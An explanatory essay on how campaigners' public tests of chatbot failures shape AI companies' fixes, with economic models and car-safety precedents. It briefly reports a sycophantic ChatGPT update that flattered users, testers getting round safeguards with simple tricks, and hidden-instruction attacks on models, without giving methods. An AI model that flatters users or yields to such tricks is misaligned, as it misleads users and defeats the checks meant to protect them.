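# How public demonstrations of AI failures by advocates affect companies' safety practices

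## What a failure demonstration is and how a lasting fix can be told from a patch

A failure demonstration is a published test or recording meant to show that a product behaves unsafely. In artificial intelligence (AI), the product is usually a chatbot, a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini that answers in ordinary language. People have also published failures of photo-labelling and image-cropping software. In November 2026, for example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, questioned ChatGPT while posing as children and judged 41% of the answers harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). That demonstration was advocacy-led, meaning that it was carried out or publicised by a group that wants a company or government to change something.

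Companies often announce a fix within days of a demonstration. The fix may be a narrow patch, which stops the failure shown but leaves similar failures in place, or a durable improvement, which lasts over time and in later versions and also reduces failures that nobody had shown. Both change the product's safeguards, meaning any measures against harmful output, whether in the model's training, a filter, the instructions given to the model or the product's access rules. The two look alike on the day of the announcement because in both cases the chatbot now declines the question used in the demonstration.

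### Accidents, lawsuits and audits

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* distinguishes AI incidents, which are actual harms, from AI hazards, which are potential dangers. An accident is an incident because someone was hurt, and nobody arranged it to make a point. A demonstration is deliberately arranged and normally exposes a hazard. In the November 2026 test, for example, ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter for a fictional 13-year-old. Companies can fairly object that no child was harmed, but the artificial set-up has the advantage that anyone can repeat the test with the same words.

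A lawsuit asks a court to remedy a claimed injury, as in the 2026 case covered by CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. The claimant has to show what the product did to one person, while a tester tries to show what it would do to anyone who asked. Tests and lawsuits can support each other. For example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate says its earlier research on ChatGPT is helping Oregon's suit against OpenAI.

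Company testing and commissioned audits differ from demonstrations mainly in who controls them. In the usual classification, set out in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a company performs a first-party audit on its own products, a contract partner or a firm hired by that partner performs a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body performs a third-party audit, typically against standards fixed beforehand. The paper adds that tests by non-profits, journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses a broader definition, which includes journalists, users and campaign organisations as third-party auditors if they have no contract with the developer.

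Who picks the questions and who can hold back the answers matter more than whether a test is called an audit or a demonstration. Raji and colleagues describe conflicting accounts of a consultant's audit of HireVue, a maker of hiring software that itself mediated the audit's publication. People who make demonstrations have no such client, but they often have no agreed standard either. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) adopts a common definition of an algorithm audit, which requires the auditor to query a system repeatedly and infer how it works and what effects it may have. Some demonstrations meet that definition, but a single screenshot does not.

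### Who makes demonstrations, and what they want

Campaign groups mostly want legislation and liability, while consumer organisations want buyers, or in this field parents, to choose differently. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas, as Bonifacic reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026). Its assessment of Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, includes a section on what the product does well, as a product review might. The group also lobbies for laws, so the categories overlap.

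Journalists need a failure that readers can grasp at once. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) recounts how a BBC reporter got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot dog eating champion. The article also covers a test in which a company, Podqi, asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands and found risky websites in 4% to 15% of the answers. Podqi's test is also a failure demonstration, though advocates didn't lead it.

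Users who expose AI failures usually begin with something that happened to them. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a programmer who found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends "gorillas", and Twitter users who together tested whether the site's cropping tool favoured white faces. Twitter had tested the tool for bias before using it. In the paper's cases, somebody noticed a problem, others spread the word, people formed and tested explanations, and sometimes a remedy followed. Users can find what professionals miss because they have backgrounds and uses the developers never considered. One team spent months removing gender and racial bias from image captions, then learned after release that its software was calling mosques and synagogues "churches".

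Testers' goals also affect which questions they ask, and campaigners have good reason to look where failures are likely. In the November 2026 test, the share of harmful answers doubled to 82% once the testers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards, so neither figure estimates how often an ordinary child receives a harmful answer. A company is right to point this out, but doing so doesn't explain why the failures happen.

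### Where a company can change the product

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers layer safeguards during training, in the finished product and in later monitoring, so that one may stop what another misses. The level at which a fix is made matters for judging it, because repairs can be quick and shallow at one level but slow and far-reaching at another.

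The deepest level is the trained model. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To change them, a company has to train the model further, for instance by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. This usually takes weeks or months. When OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model for conversations with people in mental distress, more than 170 clinicians contributed over several months, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Retraining affects everything that runs on the new version. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a Canadian test of four chatbots, points out that every outside app built on a model inherits the model's baseline safety, good or bad.

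Going back to an old model is far quicker. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on the Monday after the release, and the rollback took about 24 hours, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A rollback removes the new fault but leaves any faults the old version had.

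Filters, also called classifiers, are separate programs that screen the user's message or the model's answer. A company can adjust one without changing the main model. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it was tuning the thresholds of classifiers that had underrated the severity of some content. Companies rarely publish how long this takes, but days or weeks seems a fair guess. A filter can cover a whole subject at once, but only in products where it is switched on.

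The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places before each conversation. It is the quickest thing to change. OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's system prompt late on the Sunday night, before the rollback had begun. But such a change has limited reach. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, states in *System prompts* that its updates apply to its own apps and not to the interface through which other firms use the model. A fix made in the system prompt would therefore not help those firms' customers.

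Features and age limits govern who can use the product and how, and companies introduce them at very different speeds. Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI raised the idea of alerting a user's chosen contact in August 2025 but began to roll it out only in May 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). An age limit is unusual because it prevents even failures that nobody has yet found, whatever words would have triggered them. But it protects only the users whom the company correctly identifies as young, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) records early questions about that identification.

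Finally, a company can change its release process, meaning which tests it runs before a launch and whether a bad result can stop the launch. It can rewrite these rules in an afternoon, but they have no effect until the next release, after which they can affect every later version. OpenAI admitted that it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy before the sycophantic update, and that it went ahead even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. It then promised to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

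A fix that appears within two or three days is probably a new instruction, an adjusted filter or a rollback. Such a fix can still be useful, but the failure may remain in the underlying model.

### Five checks of durability

In an invented case, a consumer group films a chatbot called Pell advising a user to clean a shower with bleach and an acidic descaler, a mixture that gives off poisonous chlorine gas. Three days later, Pell's maker announces a fix.

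The group first does a retest, which means running the same or a similar test again after a company says it has fixed the problem. One good answer proves little, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If Pell still failed one time in ten, it would give five good answers in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Even 50 good answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Rates of that size matter when people can keep trying. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who hide malicious instructions in a model's input succeed about half the time within ten attempts, which would mean only about 7% per attempt if the attempts were independent. When the group repeats its original test, Pell passes, with 50 good answers after a month and 50 more after six months.

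The group next runs a varied test to measure transfer, the extent to which a fix also works on cases that differ from those used to make it. The group asks about bleach and ammonia, another dangerous pair, and asks in Spanish. It also runs a multi-turn test, which uses a whole conversation instead of a single question. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer, so a fix that holds for one question may fail after forty messages. The group should include harmless questions as well, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss cleaning altogether has become less useful without getting much better at recognizing danger. Pell approves of mixing bleach and ammonia in 12 of 40 conversations, which shows that the fix was a narrow patch.

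Then Pell's maker releases a new version, and the dangerous shower advice comes back in 4 of 50 answers. This is a regression, the return of a fixed failure in a later version. Checking each new version matters because they come out often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. An update can also reduce some harms while increasing others, as Steel and colleagues found with a Gemini update that left overall failure roughly unchanged.

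The company's routine practice is harder to see from outside. Suppose Pell's maker now adds 300 questions about household chemicals to the tests it runs before every launch, and a poor score can delay the launch. That would be better evidence of lasting change than the original fix, provided the company publishes the results or lets someone verify them. OpenAI made a similar commitment in October 2025, when it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. Only the results for later releases can show whether a company has kept such a commitment.

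The final check is whether, in actual use, fewer people receive the dangerous advice and fewer are poisoned. Test scores are a poor substitute. On OpenAI's own set of difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%, which cut failures by almost nine-tenths, but the company estimated a fall of 65% in real traffic. Even the traffic figure counts bad answers, not injuries. Outsiders cannot reproduce it because OpenAI holds the conversations, and the company warns that its later measurements may not be directly comparable. For Pell, the group might look at calls to poison centres, though few callers would mention a chatbot.

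Pell's first fix therefore failed. The new pre-launch tests may be a lasting improvement, and the group will have to test the next few versions to find out.

### Why timing does not prove cause

A fix could pass all five checks even if the demonstration that preceded it did not cause it. To credit the demonstration, we would need to know what the company would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. The order of events is weak evidence because companies tend to face several pressures at once.

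OpenAI's changes in 2025 show the difficulty. On 4 August the company published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which also dealt with users in distress. The same month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate released *Fake Friend*, an earlier test of ChatGPT. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025) describes how OpenAI set out further plans on 26 August, after press reports that the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide were suing it. The company wrote that it "had planned to share more after our next major update" but that recent cases weighed on it. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised parental controls within a month and said the work was already under way. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, announced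 an inquiry into chatbots used as companions (Ortutay, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*, 2025). The retrained model followed in October.

If OpenAI's account is right, events led it to make an announcement earlier than planned. We can't tell from the dates whether they also led it to retrain the model earlier or changed what the retraining contained. The events OpenAI mentioned were crises involving real users, not a campaign group's test.

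It is also hard to tell what prompted Character.AI's changes. The company restricted sexual conversations with minors on the day in October 2024 when a bereaved family sued it, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Nobody designs and ships such a change in a few hours, so the company either had already been preparing it or knew the suit was coming. A year later, when it closed open-ended chat to minors, the company credited news reports, regulators, safety experts and parents, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Two US senators had announced legislation on chatbots and minors the day before.

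Coordinated disclosure makes the order of events even harder to interpret. The tester tells the company about a flaw first and publishes it after an agreed period, as researchers did with their results on facial analysis software. The company may then release a fix before the demonstration is public, so it will seem to have acted on its own initiative even if it acted under pressure.

Statements by the parties should also be treated with some caution. A company facing lawsuits has reason to say that the work was already under way, and a campaign group that depends on donations has reason to claim the credit. Dated internal documents would be better evidence. Without them, the most useful comparison is with a company that no tester named but whose product had the same weakness. If that product improved just as fast, the demonstration probably added little. The comparison fails if the unnamed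 company made changes because of the same headlines. An analyst also can't simply subtract the effect of the lawsuits and attribute the rest to the demonstration, because Oregon is using the campaign group's research as part of its case against OpenAI.

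## Why public pressure might change a company: models and accounts from staff

A company can respond to a public demonstration of an AI failure by fixing the product, issuing a statement, adopting a policy or waiting for media coverage to fade. Economists and sociologists developed theories of such choices by studying boycotts, schools and pay schemes, mostly long before chatbots were widely used. These theories suggest when pressure should lead to a durable improvement and when a company would gain more from a narrow patch, but we can't use them to determine what a particular AI company would have done without a demonstration.

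### Campaigns as bargaining

In *Private Politics* (2003), Baron uses the title phrase for conflicts in which people try to impose their will on others without relying on lawmaking or the courts. His magazine article *Going Head to Head* (2003) gives the example of Greenpeace and Coca-Cola. In 2000 Greenpeace objected to the refrigerant gases in Coca-Cola's drinks machines, saying they contributed to global warming. It published a poster for people to paste on the machines instead of lobbying for a ban. Coca-Cola then promised to stop using the gases by the 2004 Olympics.

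Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, present a formal model of a campaign against a company. In the model, a campaigner demands a change, promises a reward if the company makes it and threatens harm if the company refuses. The company gives in if its profit after the change, plus the reward, is at least as large as its profit without the change, minus the harm. For example, if the change would cost 5 million dollars and the campaigner's praise would be worth 1 million, the company should give in if it expects refusing to cost at least 4 million.

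The product's actual danger affects this calculation only if it changes the reward or the harm. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage facility, in the Atlantic off Britain. Sales at German Shell stations dropped by 20 to 30%, and Shell abandoned the plan. Soon afterwards, as Baron recounts, an article in *Nature* concluded that sinking the Brent Spar would probably have done little environmental damage. Greenpeace also apologised for estimating that 5,000 tons of oil sludge remained on board, when Shell had estimated about 100. AI companies can reasonably worry that a vivid demonstration will similarly force them to work on a minor failure.

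The calculation also favours the cheapest change that will satisfy the campaigner. If blocking one question costs $50,000 and ends the bad publicity, a company has no reason in this bargain to spend $5 million on retraining its model. It would have a reason if the campaigner demanded good results on questions the company hadn't seen, and came back to check.

According to Baron, campaigners do best against makers of consumer goods whose customers can easily switch to a rival. That description fits chatbot makers well, but fits firms that sell AI models only to other businesses much less. Companies may also change their practices early to avoid becoming targets. Baron compares this to the US president's veto, which influences Congress even when the president doesn't use it, because Congress modifies bills in advance. A count of published demonstrations and later fixes would miss any such changes.

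Whether a company benefits from improving early depends on what campaigners do next. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company with better practices faces larger demands, and a company that seems likely to give in faces more aggressive campaigns. If campaigners treat each improvement as the starting point for another demand, a company gains little by improving voluntarily. BP faced this problem after it presented itself as an environmentally responsible oil company. A Greenpeace campaigner said that BP's image gave the group an impetus to push for what the company had implicitly promised. AI companies that complain that they are punished for good behaviour may therefore have some grounds. In the same model, though, when several companies could be the next target, each has reason to do better than the others, and the whole industry may improve.

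The best evidence on these predictions comes from boycotts. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew a lot of media attention, and attention had a larger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. The data covered 133 boycotts and 177 targeted firms, according to the Kellogg School of Management, where King works, and about 25% of the boycotts won a concession. The targets' share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement and, if the boycott lasted, by 0.7% for each day of national coverage.

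That success rate applies only to boycotts prominent enough to reach national newspapers. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail, and he calls the earlier research on share prices largely inconclusive. One study of 40 boycotts found that the targets lost market value, while another found that 54 targets gained value. A company may also decide that attention will fade. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King suggests that, with so many companies under attack from both political sides, a target might do better to "wait it out".

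### Statements and policies in place of repairs

Companies under attack often talk more about their good works. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) examined 221 boycotts and counted the targets' "prosocial claims", which are public statements about activities such as charity, disaster relief or environmental protection. The targets made an average of 2.42 claims in the period before the boycott and 3.37 in the period after. Claims fell slightly among comparison companies, each matched to a target by size, reputation and number of earlier claims but not a target of that boycott. Among the targets, each additional newspaper article about the boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of claims.

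McDonnell and King argue that such claims dilute the bad news without admitting that the critics are right. Media attention therefore seems to encourage both concessions and public relations, and a company can offer both at once. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement the coalition considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its spending with minority businesses, as King (2011) recounts in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a grant to a youth charity after a test shows its chatbot giving dangerous advice to teenagers. The grant could do some good, but it would not be evidence that the chatbot had changed.

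A company's safety policies can have little connection with its product. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many offices, programmes and procedures because the public, the courts or the professions expect them, whether or not they improve the work. When these conflict with daily work, an organisation can keep both by separating them, which the paper calls decoupling. The organisation sets vague goals, leaves practical decisions to professionals and avoids gathering data on results. The paper's examples include hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement.

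An AI company would be decoupling if it responded to a demonstration by setting up a safety council that had no influence over product launches. Meyer and Rowan also expected such organisations to minimise inspection, both by their own managers and by outsiders. Refusing to let outsiders run a retest would fit that pattern, although a company might also refuse because it wants to protect trade secrets or users' privacy.

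Meyer and Rowan's theory fits best where outsiders find an organisation's results hard to judge. They thought success would depend more on actual performance where results are easy to judge. AI companies fall in between, because anyone can see whether a chatbot gives a bad answer to a known question, but few people can tell how safe it is overall. Repeated public tests could therefore make it harder for a company to rely on appearances, at least for the failures the tests cover.

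Even a policy that a company adopts for show may have some effect. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether organisations whose practices differ from their formal policies are less effective overall. They thought public displays of commitment could lead employees to act in good faith and make things work behind the scenes. A safety office set up for public relations might hire people who take the job seriously, and those people might later gain some say over product launches.

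### How a narrow test can shift effort

Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect skills that the tests don't measure, such as creative thinking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the dispute over such pay to introduce a model of people who divide their effort among several tasks. A larger reward for one task makes people work harder at it, but it can also draw their attention away from the others. The paper mentions an extreme case in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. A chatbot maker does something similar if it blocks only the exact question used in a demonstration. Carmakers had the same kind of incentive when crash ratings tested only one side of the car.

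Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about employees, but their reasoning also works for a firm that responds to publicity instead of pay. Suppose the firm puts effort e₁ into the failure shown in a demonstration and e₂ into all its other failures. Each unit of effort earns a reward, p₁ or p₂, because it helps the firm avoid bad publicity, lawsuits or lost customers. The total cost of the effort is:

(e₁² + e₂²)/2 + 0.5e₁e₂

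The squared terms mean that each additional unit of effort costs more than the one before. The last term means that work on one problem raises the cost of work on the other, as would happen if both needed the same few engineers.

The firm should add effort to each task until the last unit costs exactly what it earns. One more small unit of e₁ costs e₁ + 0.5e₂, and one more small unit of e₂ costs e₂ + 0.5e₁. (These are the derivatives of the total cost.) The firm's best choice therefore satisfies two equations:

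p₁ = e₁ + 0.5e₂

p₂ = e₂ + 0.5e₁

Rearranging the equation for p₂ gives e₂ = p₂ − 0.5e₁. Substituting this into the equation for p₁ gives p₁ = 0.75e₁ + 0.5p₂. Solving for e₁, and doing the same for e₂, gives:

e₁ = (4p₁ − 2p₂)/3

e₂ = (4p₂ − 2p₁)/3

Before the demonstration, both rewards are 1, so each effort is (4 − 2)/3, or 0.67. The demonstration raises the reward for fixing the known failure to 1.5. Effort on that failure rises to (6 − 2)/3, or 1.33, while effort on the other failures halves to (4 − 3)/3, or 0.33, even though the reward for fixing them hasn't changed.

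Now suppose the testers are equally likely to test the known failure or the others, and the firm can't predict which. The extra reward of 0.5 is then worth 0.25 for each kind of work, so both rewards become 1.25. The firm's effort on each rises to (5 − 2.5)/3, or 0.83.

| Situation | Rewards (shown, others) | Effort on the failure shown | Effort on all others | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
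| Before the demonstration | 1 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| After a predictable test | 1.5 and 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| After an unpredictable test | 1.25 and 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

Both tests produce the same total effort, but that effort costs the firm 1.04 under the unpredictable test instead of 1.17, because the firm doesn't push one task to the point where further work becomes very expensive.

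The numbers are invented, and the fall in effort on other failures depends on the last term in the cost formula. If work on one problem made the other neither harder nor easier, that term would be zero. The predictable test would then raise e₁ from 1 to 1.5 and leave e₂ at 1. If work on one problem made the other easier, both efforts would rise. With −0.5 in place of 0.5, e₁ would go from 2 to 2.67 and e₂ from 2 to 2.33. This could happen if engineers built a testing tool for the publicised failure and then used it to find others. The two kinds of work seem more likely to compete for staff in the first days after a demonstration, when a company has no time to hire anyone or build new tools.

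The example also assumes that fixing the known failure does nothing to prevent the others. In practice, it may help prevent them. If each unit of e₁ protected against the other failures as much as half a unit of e₂, that protection would be the same before and after the predictable test (0.67 + 0.33 before, and 0.33 + 0.67 after). If e₁ protected against them more than that, even a narrow demonstration would improve safety in general.

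The unpredictable test has an advantage only if the firm cannot guess what the testers will ask and the testers have enough questions to cover the other failures. If a campaign group changes only a few words each time, its test is still fairly predictable.

Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time because it would draw attention away from qualities that are hard to measure, such as care over details. If those qualities are essential and the builder will provide them to a reasonable extent without a bonus, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price. An AI company could similarly argue against demonstrations altogether, saying that its safety staff would choose their priorities better without public tests of single failures. This argument works only if the company would do enough of the less visible work anyway. OpenAI released its April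 2025 update without a pre-launch test for sycophancy, which is a reason to doubt that companies always do enough of it.

Organising the work differently may help more than stopping the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the easiest-to-measure tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could have one team repair publicised failures and another look for unknown ones, so that a scandal wouldn't interrupt the search. The arrangement would fail if managers moved people from the search team to the repair team whenever a failure made the news.

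By 1990, McDonald's had agreed, under pressure from campaigners, to replace its foam sandwich boxes. It then formed a joint task force with the campaign group Environmental Defense, whose members spent a day working in one of the restaurants. Baron reports that the task force found that 79% of the waste on the premises came from behind the counter. Its 1991 report listed 40 steps for reducing solid waste by 80%. Public pressure had first changed the packaging that customers could see, but the broader plan required access to the company's operations. The 80% figure was a target and doesn't show how much waste McDonald's actually avoided.

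### What staff say prompts safety work

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten major companies for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), and also surveyed 267 practitioners. They asked about fairness, which includes whether a product works worse for some groups of people than for others. Teams often learned about serious problems from customer complaints or negative news coverage, partly because they lacked good ways to search for such problems themselves. These teams could therefore learn of a problem from a public demonstration, as well as feel pressure to fix it.

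Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) reported a similar pattern in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, based on interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Organisations most often acted in response to outside pressure, such as from the media or regulators. Interviewees hoped organisations would come to anticipate problems, and some described early moves in that direction. They also said responsible AI work could be neglected because it wasn't clearly anyone's responsibility.

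Both decoupling and the pull of measurable goals appear in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study by Ali, Christin and colleagues of technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The workers described policies that had little connection with practice or results. They struggled to get attention in companies focused on product launches, and ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics the companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on, and they took personal risks when they raised concerns.

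A team that learns of a failure from outsiders doesn't always know what to change. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, staff who already involved users in looking for failures said they had difficulty turning the users' reports into specific changes. A company may therefore sometimes make a narrow patch because its staff don't understand the cause well, rather than because they want to appease critics.

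These accounts make it plausible that publicity prompts safety work, but they can't show how much of that work would have happened anyway. People may remember a scandal as the start of a project because it was dramatic, even if colleagues had been preparing the change for months. Staff who agree to an interview may care more about safety or be more frustrated than those who decline. Engineers may not know what lawyers and executives discussed, and confidentiality rules may stop them from describing what they do know. The interviews also don't measure whether products failed less often afterwards.

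The four studies mostly concern AI products from before chatbots were widely used, so their findings may not hold for companies that now have large safety teams and update their models every few weeks. Dated work records from such a company could show whether engineers had to leave other safety work to fix a publicised failure, as the effort model assumes.

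## What happened after campaigns against unsafe consumer products

Campaigners published demonstrations of failures in cars and children's pyjamas decades before chatbots were sold. Government tests, court rulings and accident records exist for these cases from long after the publicity ended. Some of these records contradict what campaigners said at the time, and others contradict what the companies said.

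### The Corvair and the 1966 safety law

Ralph Nader, an American lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He accused the whole car industry of neglecting safety, but devoted the first chapter to the Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engined car made by General Motors (GM). He argued that the rear suspension of the 1960 to 1963 models could make the car skid out of control or roll over in a turn. GM hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president apologised for this at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Later that year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which allowed the federal government to set safety standards for all new cars. Senate hearings on car safety had begun before the book appeared, so Congress might have acted without it, though perhaps later or less firmly.

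The book can't have caused the redesign of the Corvair, because GM had already changed the suspension. GM's own figures appear in NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972), a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety agency. They put the sideways acceleration at which a driver lost control at 0.60 g for the 1961 model, 0.68 g for the 1964 model and 0.70 g for the 1965 model. (One g is the acceleration of a falling object.)

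NHTSA began its evaluation after Nader wrote to the government in 1970. It tested a 1963 Corvair against five other cars and concluded that the early Corvair was no more likely to go out of control or roll over than some cars of its time. In a hard turn, between 0.4 and 0.5 g, the Corvair began to turn more sharply than the driver was steering, but the agency found that ordinary drivers seldom attempt turns above about 0.3 g. In accident records from Utah, adjusted for drivers' ages, a rollover did the main damage in 9.1% of Corvair accidents and 9.2% of accidents in other light American cars. In a second set of records, the figures were 14.8% for the Corvair and 10.9% for the other cars, a difference that NHTSA called slight.

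*This Day In History* reports that Nader called the study a "shoddy, internally contradictory whitewash" and objected that NHTSA had tested only the 1963 model of the early Corvair. The agency also refused a request for outside observers and acknowledged that nobody had validated its test manoeuvres against real driving. Three independent engineers nevertheless endorsed the findings, which remain the best evidence on the early Corvair.

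The agency also examined a film that Ford had made to compare its Falcon with the Corvair, in which the Corvair repeatedly skids off the track. A Ford executive sent his analysis of the film to the Senate, and Nader made the material public. NHTSA's engineers timed the film frame by frame and calculated that the Corvair was going about 35 mph in one test, compared with the executive's figure of 30. That raised the estimated sideways acceleration from 0.4 to 0.52 g. In another test, they saw the Corvair's driver turn the wheel further into the bend, for no apparent reason, just as the car passed the camera.

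Nader's best-known charge was therefore probably exaggerated, but the law that followed applied to every new car and covered many other dangers. At first the law did little about poor handling, the danger described in the book's opening chapter. There was still no federal handling standard in 1972.

### The Suzuki Samurai

In 1988 Consumers Union, the non-profit publisher of *Consumer Reports*, tested how small four-wheel-drive vehicles behaved when a driver swerved. Time reported that the Suzuki Samurai tended to tip at about 40 mph. *Consumer Reports* rated it "not acceptable", the magazine's first such rating in ten years, and dramatic footage of the tests aired on television. Sales fell by nearly 70% before partly recovering, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Safety Agency Won’t Probe Suzuki Samurai Overturnings*.

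Suzuki immediately called the tests shoddy and biased at a press conference where its spokesman admitted that the company hadn't yet seen the data (Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki Calls Consumer Group's Safety Tests on Samurai 'Flawed'*). It later made a more serious complaint. In a press release carried by The Auto Channel (2002), Suzuki said that the Samurai had completed the magazine's usual course 37 times without tipping, and that the testers had then changed the course to make it tip. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that Suzuki's lawyer counted 71 runs in the Samurai, 42 more than in the Isuzu Trooper. Testing a product until it fails shows that it can fail, but doesn't allow a fair comparison with rivals that had fewer chances to fail.

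In *CU Statement to the US Senate Regarding Safety Risks of SUVs*, Pittle (2003) said that Consumers Union had evaluated 134 vehicles since 1988 and named only three other models, including a later Trooper, that had tipped badly enough to be "not acceptable". The test didn't fail every vehicle, but this doesn't settle whether the testers treated the Samurai fairly in 1988.

Government researchers gave the magazine limited support. NHTSA had reports of 113 Samurai rollovers and 25 deaths, but it declined to investigate in 1988 because many of the drivers were young and inexperienced, and half the accidents involved alcohol. Commercial Motor reported that all the four-wheel-drive vehicles British officials tested passed the international standard test, but several lifted their wheels on a modified version of the Consumers Union test. In *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (1996), NHTSA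 refused another petition and stated that the Samurai's rollover record was no worse than that of most other light utility vehicles but significantly worse than that of most passenger cars. The weakness the magazine publicized in the Samurai was probably common to the whole class of vehicles.

The federal government took 15 years to respond to the wider problem of vehicle stability. NHTSA agreed in 1988 to work on a minimum stability standard, but gave up in 1994 because carmakers would have had to redesign their vehicles at great expense. In 1996 Consumers Union petitioned again, this time for a test with published results. Congress required such a test in 2000, after a scandal over Bridgestone/Firestone tyres, and NHTSA's *Notices and Final Rules* (2003) records that it was added to the federal ratings. Pittle credited Congress with the decisive role. NHTSA chose two manoeuvres, the J-turn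 and the fishhook, instead of the magazine's test.

Consumers Union (2013) also says that major carmakers had for many years used a manoeuvre like its own in their own tests. That would be a lasting change in routine practice, perhaps more important than anything that happened to the Samurai. But Consumers Union has an interest in saying so, and carmakers may have had other reasons to adopt the manoeuvre.

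Suzuki didn't sue until 1996, after the magazine had repeated its verdict in special issues and fund-raising appeals (Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki to Get Trial on SUV Claims*). An appeals court let the case go to a jury, though one dissenting judge warned that forcing Consumers Union to trial would be "the death of consumer ratings" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court permits disparagement suit against Consumer Reports* (2003)). The parties settled in 2004 without any payment. Consumers Union didn't retract anything, including its original headline that the Samurai "rolls over too easily", but it agreed to a statement that it had never meant that the vehicle "easily rolls over in routine driving conditions" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* (2004)).

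### The staged truck fire

In November 1992 the NBC programme *Dateline* broadcast a 15-minute report on GM pickup trucks built between 1973 and 1987, whose fuel tanks were mounted outside the frame. About a minute of it showed a test crash in which a truck caught fire. NBC didn't tell viewers that the testers had fitted igniters to make sure any leaking petrol would burn. GM sued the following February, and NBC apologised on air the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit*.

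Pew Research Center's *NBC’s Believability Burned* (1993) reported that the episode had damaged public trust in NBC News. According to Goodale in *Communications and Media Law*, the testers told law firms investigating the broadcast that a broken headlamp, not the igniters, had started the fire. Even if that is true, NBC had hidden the use of igniters, which viewers needed to know about to judge the test.

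The trucks did have a serious weakness. NHTSA had opened an investigation in December 1992, at the request of two campaign groups, and it asked GM to recall the trucks two months after NBC's apology. NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation; Public Proceeding Scheduled* (1994) reported that, for the same number of registered trucks, side crashes involving fire killed 2.8 times as many people in the GM trucks as in Ford pickups, and 2.5 times as many as in Dodge pickups. GM argued that the difference came from who drove the trucks and how. NHTSA rejected this, partly because deaths caused by fire in side crashes had fallen sharply after GM moved the tanks inside the frame, starting with the 1988 models.

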